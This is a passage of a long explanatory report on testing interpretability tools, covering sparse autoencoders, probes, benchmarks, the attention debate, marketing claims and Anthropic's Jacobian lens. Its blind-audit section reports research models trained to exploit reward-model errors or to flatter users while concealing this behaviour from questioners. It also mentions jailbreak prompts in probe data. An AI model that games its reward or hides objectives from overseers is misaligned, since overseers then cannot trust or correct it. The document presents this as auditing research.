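Prompting steered the model best by far, and subtracting one average from another beat SAEs at both steering and detection. Counting words nearly matched the best detectors without using any activations, apparently by exploiting statistical quirks in model-written text. The detection test was therefore easier than it sounds, which makes the labelled SAE units' score of 0.695 look worse.

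Much of that failure came from the labels. When the researchers used the training examples to choose an SAE unit, detection rose to 0.917, so the SAEs often contained a unit that tracked the concept, but the published label pointed to a different one. Steering didn't improve. The linear probe was also excellent at detection and nearly useless for steering.

Prompting had an advantage in this test because Google had already trained these versions of Gemma to follow instructions. The comparison still seems fair, because anyone who wants the model to mention a bridge can use that training too and has no reason not to. However, the test didn't cover some weaknesses of prompting. For example, users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions.

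Wu and colleagues partly blamed poor labels for the SAE scores and wondered whether better ones would help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma-2-9B, matched SAE units to the tags users had put on the posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these units scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

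This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA isn't fair by the rules above. LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts, while the SAEs were scored on concepts selected because they fitted some unit well. Prompting also did better with the new tags than with the old labels, and LoRA might have too. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags. The result is better evidence about labels, because steering with a unit usually produced the topic that its tag named, even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose units only by what activated them. They still call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it will be much use in products.

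### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEs might be more useful for building classifiers. If their units are close to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence contains "living room".

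For each SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations, with ten settings tried for each. The researchers then imitated someone who has all these methods available and must pick one for each task using validation examples:

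what SAEs add = test score when SAE probes are among the options − test score when they aren't

They call this the "quiver of arrows". It avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting whichever did best on the test set, and treating a lucky result as a real advantage.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Ordinary probes already do well when data are plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One unit detected "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99, where 0.5 is guessing) but scored only 0.64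 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

An Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that took each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues later tried the same method on 60 tasks, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes read only the last token. But the baselines still read only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks.

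SAE units also revealed faults in the datasets. One unit that responded mainly to punctuation was good at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe pointed to the same fault when the researchers ran it on other text and looked at what activated it most.

Another SAE unit seemed to find ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly marked as grammatical. Ordinary probes could find such sentences too, but the single unit did considerably better on them than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. The unit and the probe had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the unit must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

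*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to outperform the baseline. The gains disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on SAEs and released the collection that AxBench used. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described how the team had tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests from users, a task that people outside the field care about.

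They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma-2-9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The key test used about 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts. The team expected a probe built on a few SAE units to do well there because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

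Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts (0.999). Single SAE units couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 units could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To find out why, the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, these probes lost at most about 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones. So the SAEs were discarding information needed for the task, and this was barely detectable on the familiar prompts.

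The test could not show much advantage for SAEs, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. It also understated how much SAEs helped. Early on, an SAE unit that responded to question marks separated the two kinds of prompt very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this problem, and the linear probe benefited from the cleaner data. Smith and colleagues suspect they could have found the problem without SAEs, but they aren't sure they would have.

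The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of the probing results together with AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and other failures. It said the probing results alone wouldn't have been enough. It kept SAEs as one tool among several and turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after further training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

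### Detection or discovery

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE, whose units matched every concept in the model, might not produce probes that work better on new prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are now much less sure that an ideal SAE should have won.

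Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that "harmful" in this test means what the dataset builders meant by it. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that found the model's concept would do worse than a probe trained on the human concept. The simpler explanation, that the SAE missed the concept, is also possible, and we can't tell from this experiment which is correct.

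A stronger reply is that SAEs should be used to find unexpected concepts, not to detect known ones. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already suspect it and have examples of it. An SAE provides a list of candidates before anyone knows what to look for, as it did with the question marks. Someone on the DeepMind side of the exchange agreed that most of the good applications were of this kind, but thought they should have been easier to find if SAEs were as valuable as people had hoped.

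Discovery needs baselines too. Reading a sample of the prompts might also have revealed that only one dataset contained questions.

Marks sees more value in tasks where people know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which all the doctors are men. Someone can read the labels of the SAE units that the classifier relies on and remove the units about gender, without needing any biographies of female doctors. Marks and his colleagues showed that this works, but other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought and that he is less confident the method will work on harder ones. His general argument still holds, though, because deleting words works only if the unwanted information is in particular words.

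### Tests with planted answers

In all these comparisons, nobody knows which concepts the model uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the tool on cases where they set the answer themselves, such as the artificial features of Korznikov and colleagues or small transformers compiled from ordinary programs. Failure on a compiled transformer is a serious problem for a tool, but success there doesn't guarantee success on a trained model, whose weights are much messier.

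*MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, provides a middle case between these models and ordinary ones. One part compares methods for finding circuits. Methods based on gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. The other part takes a variable from a known algorithm for the task and compares how well different methods locate it in the model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best, while SAE units did no better than the raw numbers in the activation vector. Like ordinary probes, distributed alignment search had supervision that the SAEs lacked.

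### Blind audits

A blind audit plants a behaviour instead of a feature. One group of researchers trains a model to do something undesirable, and investigators try to identify the behaviour without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, even where this made its answers worse. Four teams then tried to find this hidden objective. Three succeeded, using SAEs, conversations designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

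The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed. Marks later said that semantic search had proved a good baseline in this game. It finds passages in the training data by meaning and doesn't need the model's activations. The game also involved only one model and four teams, which is too few to draw firm conclusions.

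Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models, and researchers can change its tools and count how often it succeeds.

The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. The training method also mattered a lot. The behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from made-up documents than in models trained on demonstrations of it, and extra training against confession made detection harder still.

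So neither exercise shows that access to a model's internals beats talking to it. AuditBench has limits, since an agent may use a tool less well than a skilled person would, and a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. But a company that sells a tool for finding hidden behaviour can now use a public test to compare the tool with talking to the model.

### Testing the benchmarks

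Benchmarks can be flawed too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, which he had helped write. He checked six of its metrics in three ways.

He began with noise, by scoring the same SAE five times and changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

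2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9 × s

before the gap is unlikely to be noise at the usual 5% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs. On one metric, s was 0.008, so a new SAE that beat an old one by 0.02 would have shown nothing.

He then made artificial activations from 16,384 planted features and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 units. He could compute how closely each SAE's directions matched the planted ones and check whether the metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

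| Metric | Noise, as a share of the score | Correlation with the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with a few SAE units | 0.2 to 0.3% | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Predicting activations from automated labels | 0.5% | Not testable |
| Editing one fact and sparing others (RAVEL) | 0.2 to 2.8% | Not testable |
| Removing a bias from a classifier (SCR) | 4.4% | 0.65 with 10 units removed, −0.64 with 500 |
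| Damaging one classifier and sparing others (TPP) | 16 to 39% | −0.03 with 10 units removed |

(Labels and facts need real language, which artificial activations don't have. The noise figures for SCR and TPP are for versions that remove few units.)

For the remaining check, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly while they trained on a real model's activations. A good metric should rise as training goes on, but when he computed SCR and TPP by removing 500 units, both fell. On SCR, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs also scored higher than a perfect SAE, which he had built from the planted features. He advises people to stop using both metrics.

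The most reliable metric was a version of the probing test that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. It could distinguish very different SAE designs but was less reliable for small variations on one design, which is what most papers on new SAEs compare. When Chanin trained four such variants with three seeds each, several metrics ranked a different variant first for every seed. Only seven of the 34 scores he computed could distinguish differences between the variants from noise. Four of those seven measure how well an SAE rebuilds activations, which is poor evidence that it has found the right features.

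Chanin used only one language model for the training test, and his planted features may not behave like real ones. Even so, a paper that reports a small gain on one of these metrics from a single run has probably not shown an improvement.

### Useful now, or true first

Researchers disagree about what interpretability research is for. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs will ever help with hard problems, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should make something new possible today. They want SAEs tested against well-made baselines on tasks that someone can describe without mentioning interpretability. Researchers can check whether an SAE catches more harmful requests than a baseline does, but they can't check it against a model's true concepts, which may not even exist. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and other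 members of the team extend this approach to interpretability research in general. They ask researchers to measure progress on such tasks and to try the simplest method first.

Others want a complete account of how models work, whether or not it is useful along the way. Barez and colleagues list this as "ambitious" interpretability, alongside the pragmatic kind. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, for example, agarriga says that SAEs didn't help him at all in his own research. He still wants people to keep improving them because he thinks that nobody can fully understand how language models think without finding the concepts they use, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far.

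The ambitious side is right that an explanation can be true and useless. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" correctly predicted a new kind of error, but nobody needs it to complete sentences about Mary and John. Baselines also keep changing, so a method that does worse than prompting today may do better on a future model that has learned to hide things in conversation. And a failure on one task may only mean that the researchers chose a bad task, which Marks thinks happens often.

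Researchers can excuse anything by saying it will be useful later, so a field that accepts this excuse needs another way to find out when it is wrong. Marks, who criticised DeepMind's choice of task, thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should already be useful. That seems a reasonable bet, though not a certain one. Researchers who don't accept it still have to show that their tools can predict the results of new interventions and recover planted answers.

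Neither position helps a company that sells a tool for catching wrong answers. If a linear probe catches more of them, the company has a serious problem, however well its tool explains the model.

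## Why unvalidated claims recur and how to spot them

Few of these tests are new. Random-weight checks for saliency maps existed in 2018 and control tasks for probes in 2019, but SAEs had been popular for about two years before Heap and colleagues tested them on randomly weighted models with billions of parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a cycle that began when a breakthrough in 2023 brought high hopes and tens of millions of dollars. By 2024 and 2025, features that had seemed crisp looked vague, and different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model. Newer methods have now revived the excitement.

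Attention weights went through much the same cycle earlier. The dispute over them is worth studying because the critics reran the original experiments and both sides released their code.

### The attention dispute of 2019

Language researchers had often presented attention weights as a view of how a model works. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that habit, and admitted that one of them had shared it. Their models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector h for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each word a weight w, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

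prediction = f(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)

A heatmap of attention weights seems to show which words were responsible for the prediction. If it does, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in the prediction when they deleted each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.44 for gradients and 0.34 for deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, neither average exceeded 0.21. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

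They then kept every word's vector and shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times per text. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the heatmap highlighted "waste". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling typically changed that by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed by close to the maximum possible amount. In the film review, one alternative emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction.

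Hospital records were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in such records are decisive.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component that was trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, perhaps to values that the component would never produce. Many sets of weights could also give the same prediction, because an average film review had 179 words and the prediction was a single number. Searching separately for each review made such weights even easier to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another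 explanation doesn't make the first one false.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts (on one, F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones), so they dropped those datasets from the argument. They also trained eight copies with different random seeds. For patient records without diabetes, the weights varied so much between copies that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

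For a fairer search, they trained a whole second network, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights different:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The adversary succeeded, though its weights differed less than those from the original search. It scored 0.906 on film reviews, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model.

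Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word by itself. If the weights pick out important words, they should help the network. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, full model's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
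| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The full model's weights helped on all four datasets, and the adversary's did worse than equal weights on two. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right as a claim about what information the weights contain, but it doesn't show that the full model's prediction depended on those words. The adversary's weights may also be a poor guide simply because its recurrent layers can move information from one position to another, and the simple network has no access to what they moved.

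The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that very different weights can accompany the same prediction, and that this should worry anyone who treats a heatmap as the one faithful account. They didn't settle when such alternatives exist, or whether the weights explain a given prediction in a given model. Later researchers mostly tried to improve on raw weights. Serrano and Smith deleted words until the model changed its decision, and *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports their finding that weights combined with gradients predicted the important words better than weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another fix, which accounts for vector lengths, and the blunter question of why anyone needs attention for this when other importance measures exist. According to *Attention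 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some researchers now think that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends heavily on the task. Neither side tested transformers, whose many heads and layers make a single heatmap even harder to interpret.

### Why the next method repeats the mistake

Most claims about a language model's internals can't be checked against a known right answer. Jain and Wallace, for example, had no way to know which words were really responsible for a prediction, so they used gradients and deletion as stand-ins and said that these weren't the ground truth either. A wrong explanation of an activation can go unnoticed because it has no obvious symptom. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE feature for refusing requests that other researchers had found using chat conversations. The feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text, but anyone who had looked only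 at chats would have had no reason to doubt it.

Displays also persuade people who don't understand them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in a census dataset and watched 11 others look for them. Six used a model built to be easy to interpret, with charts of each input's effect, and five used SHAP. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so predicted income spiked at 38. Four of the 11 noticed. Three noticed that two columns held the same information, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but that question needed little help from the charts.

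Everyone in that exercise had a tool, so the counts don't show how many problems people would have found without one. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. More worryingly, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial, and some trusted a tool because it had charts and was publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they saw suspicious signs or the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced people did this less. These tools were for tabular data, but a graph of a transformer's activations is no easier to understand.

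Selected examples make unvalidated claims harder to spot. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models use a word after being told not to. Where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word 0.011 of its attention on average, and "Do not" only 0.006. When the model obeyed, the figures were 0.012 and 0.006. Giving more attention to the word than to the prohibition therefore can't explain why the model sometimes failed, though a heatmap of one failure would suggest that it does. A reader shown only failures couldn't discover the mistake. The paper also warns that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it.

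It can be easy to raise a score without improving the explanation. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layers with layers that don't mix information between words, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from about 0.44 to 0.67 on film reviews, and from at most 0.21 to at least 0.75 on the sports posts. Someone who wanted to promote attention as an explanation could have reported only the results from those simpler models. The SAE metrics that Chanin audited could mislead in less obvious ways, since some of them got worse as training went on.

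Unvalidated claims also recur because people use "explanation" in different senses. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separated transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact. Jain and Wallace used his idea of transparency and asked whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation doesn't count against the first. Both arguments are sound, so the question "Is attention explanation?" has no answer until someone defines "explanation". Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made a related complaint in 2020, in a critique that Lee and colleagues drew on when they demanded falsifiable claims.

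Weak rewards for replication probably contribute too, though it's hard to say how much. A new tool can lead to a paper, a product or an investment, whereas repeating someone else's experiment usually leads to less. One exception is Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, which was partly a replication and is routinely cited beside the original in later papers.

### Who made the strong claim

The most exaggerated wording can come from anyone between the researcher and the reader, not just journalists. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that sells interpretability tools, launched one called Silico in April 2026.

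| Where the wording appears | Wording | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's product page | "See inside every prediction" | A definition of "see inside" |
| The same page | Users can see when predictions come from "real understanding" | Evidence about the mechanism |
| MIT Technology Review's headline | The tool "lets you debug LLMs" | Bugs that people fixed with it, compared with other methods |
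| An automated summary | "unprecedented transparency" | A definition, and a comparison with earlier tools |
| Another summary | "unprecedented level of fine-grained control" | Steering or training experiments with controls |

Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, contrasts "real understanding" of biology, reasoning or the physical world with accidental correlations in the data. This is a claim about mechanism in any model a customer might bring, but the page reports no tests, baselines or failures. A product page is an advertisement, so Goodfire may well have run tests and published them elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's headline, *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026), makes a weaker claim, because a tool can help people debug a model without explaining it.

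The phrase "unprecedented transparency" comes from a summary of that article on another website, under the heading "AI Article Analysis". *Goodfire Releases Silico Tool for Debugging LLMs* (2026), a summary that also credits MIT Technology Review, applies "unprecedented" to control over a model instead of visibility. Claims about visibility and control need different evidence, and neither summary attributes the word to anyone who could be asked to defend it. Synced also added "unprecedented" to its account of Meta's transparency tool. The word is a useful warning sign, but the main problem here is Goodfire's own phrase, "real understanding", which claims far more than the nearly meaningless "unprecedented transparency" and would be much harder to substantiate.

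Goodfire has used language like this before. Its 2024 press release described its product as the first to apply interpretability research to understanding and editing models in practice, and compared its controls to brain surgery. A year later, the announcement in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) promised "direct, programmable access to [the model's] internal thoughts" and quoted the chief executive, Eric Ho, as saying that nobody understands the mechanisms by which AI models fail. Goodfire has since raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That much money gives the company a reason to make strong claims, though it doesn't make them false. Goodfire also employs people who know the tests well, including Tom McGrath, who led the study of the Hydra effect.

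More recently, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire wrote that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of his evidence was a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, in which he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit seems to count each side separately.) *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that collects the reactions, quotes an observer who saw people outside interpretability treating the result as a second coming while interpretability researchers called it fine. The post describes the work as solid but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

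Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote on social media that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In a longer essay for Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he cautioned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Anyone who read only the post would have missed these doubts.

Many tools now reach the public through forums, code repositories and preprints, without a company or journal behind them, and some of their makers use language models to write the descriptions. No one knows how common unvalidated claims are among these tools. The cases above show how a claim can grow, but they are not a representative sample.

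### The case for publishing before the tests are done

Demanding every test before publication would be a mistake. A field needs both exploratory work, which looks for patterns worth investigating, and confirmatory work, which tests a prediction fixed in advance. Most of the tests in this report also have critics, so a researcher who waited until a tool had passed all of them to everyone's satisfaction might never publish.

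Early release also lets other people do the testing. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the quality of Jain and Wallace's code helped them reproduce and change the experiments quickly. Wiegreffe and Pinter first posted their argument on a blog, and after the discussion there, Jain and Wallace uploaded a revised paper that addressed some of the points. The field would have learned less, and more slowly, if either pair had kept their work private until it was beyond dispute.

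Researchers can't confirm a hypothesis with the same data that led them to it. If they pick layer 20 for an entropy score by trying every layer, they can publish the result and say how they picked it. To confirm it, they need to commit to layer 20 and then test it on new questions. Until then, they can say that layer 20 looks promising, but not that it reveals the model's uncertainty.

The weak point in the argument for early publication is that qualifications get lost. Cammarata wrote "preliminary," but many readers ignored it. Researchers can't control what others write, but they can put the qualification in the main claim rather than later in the text, and say what result would change their minds.

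### Reading an announcement

A reader can check most announcements in a few minutes. For example, on another company page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire reports that it cut a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by 58% by using interpretability to guide training. It also says that each intervention cost about 90 times less than using another language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

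1. Find the level of the claim. The 58% is about usefulness, and it could be true even if Goodfire had misunderstood what it was measuring inside the model. If an announcement offers only words such as "visibility" or "insight", assume that the tool records numbers and nothing more.
2. Look for a null model. Here, it might be the same training guided by a randomised version of the internal signal. Without one, the result may come from something other than what the tool claims to have found, such as the extra training.
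3. Look for a baseline. Goodfire's comparison with a language-model judge is a real one, but it concerns cost, and a cheaper method may remove fewer hallucinations. If there is no baseline at all, the tool may work and still not be worth using.
4. Look for an intervention on the model's internals, with controls. If there isn't one, the evidence can support at most a claim that information is decodable, whatever verb the announcement uses. Retraining does change the model, but many things change at once, so a better model afterwards doesn't confirm the explanation that guided the training.
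5. Look for failures, including side effects and the share of cases in which the tool found nothing. Goodfire's statement about benchmarks is a check for side effects. If an announcement contains only successes, there is no way to tell whether they are typical.
6. Look for released code, data and the exact model version. A company may have good commercial reasons to withhold them, but outsiders then can't rerun the experiment, and its figures remain the company's word.

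When an item is missing, the claim may still be true, but readers should accept only a lower level of claim for now. They can ask the maker about the missing item.

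## Two tools of 2026 assessed: the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Anthropic published two tools with long technical papers, so readers can apply the whole procedure to both. The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in whole sentences. Anthropic tested both mainly on its own Claude models.

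People present both tools as ways to read a model's thoughts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say the lens offers "a window into a model's thought processes". Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, says NLAs let people "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". Claims about "thoughts" are as hard to refute as claims about "visibility". The narrower claims that the words the lens returns name information the model is using, and that an NLA's sentences are true of the activation they describe, are easier to test.

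### From a middle layer to a list of words

The logit lens works badly where a middle layer's vector isn't yet in the last layer's format. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts the vector first:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token position.
2. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number of h would change each number in the last layer's vector, at that position and at every later one. This grid of rates is a Jacobian matrix.
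3. Average the Jacobians over the positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is J, one fixed matrix per layer.
4. For any new activation, multiply it by J, then apply the model's usual normalisation, unembedding matrix W and softmax.

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, which in the last layer are the scores for "the" and "spider". Suppose also that raising the first number in a middle layer by 1 raises the second number in the last layer by 2 on average, and that nothing else has any average effect. J then turns the middle-layer vector (3, 0) into (0, 6), so the J-lens gives "spider" as the top word. The logit lens leaves the vector unchanged, so it gives "the".

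The averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects how the model uses the information in that particular prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, information about spiders raises the score for "8". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts should leave the general tendency to say "spider".

The tuned lens also converts vectors, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see the steps before the answer.

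The comparison of lenses used six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these steps most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on four. Averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses.

### What "J-space" means

Multiplying W by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called that token's J-lens vector. The J-space at a given layer is the set of points that a small number of these vectors can produce when added together in positive amounts. The number is usually 25 or fewer. For example, an activation might be close to

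3 × "spider" + 2 × "legs" + 1 × "web"

and the sum is then its J-space component. The limit on the number of vectors is essential. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so without a limit the J-lens vectors could build practically any activation.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at every layer. It is easy to confuse with what they call the workspace range, the range of layers where they find the J-space has its most interesting effects. This range runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The lens shows mostly noise in earlier layers, and in later layers it shows the token that the model is about to produce.

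The term "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The J-space component is small, never accounting for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

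The paper's best-known experiment uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

new h = h + V(swapped amounts − original amounts)

V holds the two J-lens vectors. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside those two directions the same. Applying the swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

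They also ran swaps in bulk. Success here means that the answer implied by the swap became the model's first choice.

| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The unspoken step in 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| A country, month, animal or number named in the prompt | 76 of 192 |
| The same, at double strength | 101 of 192 |
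| Countries only, normal strength | 42 of 48 |
| Numbers only, normal strength | 0 of 48 |

Most of the failures occurred where the lens had barely shown the original concept before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

If the "spider" vector contained some of the "8" vector, the swap would change the answer directly and reveal nothing about an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if both swaps do the same thing.

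The Jacobian lens paper also tests whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same concept, without using the lens, and split the result into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, although it made up only 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they repeated the remainder swap while holding the concept's J-space amounts fixed, success fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space later in the run.

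This is good evidence that the model uses these concepts, and better than most tools provide. Finding the concepts in the J-space is less surprising, because the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's output.

The lens shows much less about mechanism. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", it showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Patches built without the lens took effect at the same depths. The researchers also used J-lens vectors to draw an attribution graph for the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5. The graph showed the model doubling 21, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is correct for 21 * 3 + 7. But the graph didn't show how the model got 21, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. Most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activations that the lens couldn't label.

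### Words in the lens that the model doesn't use

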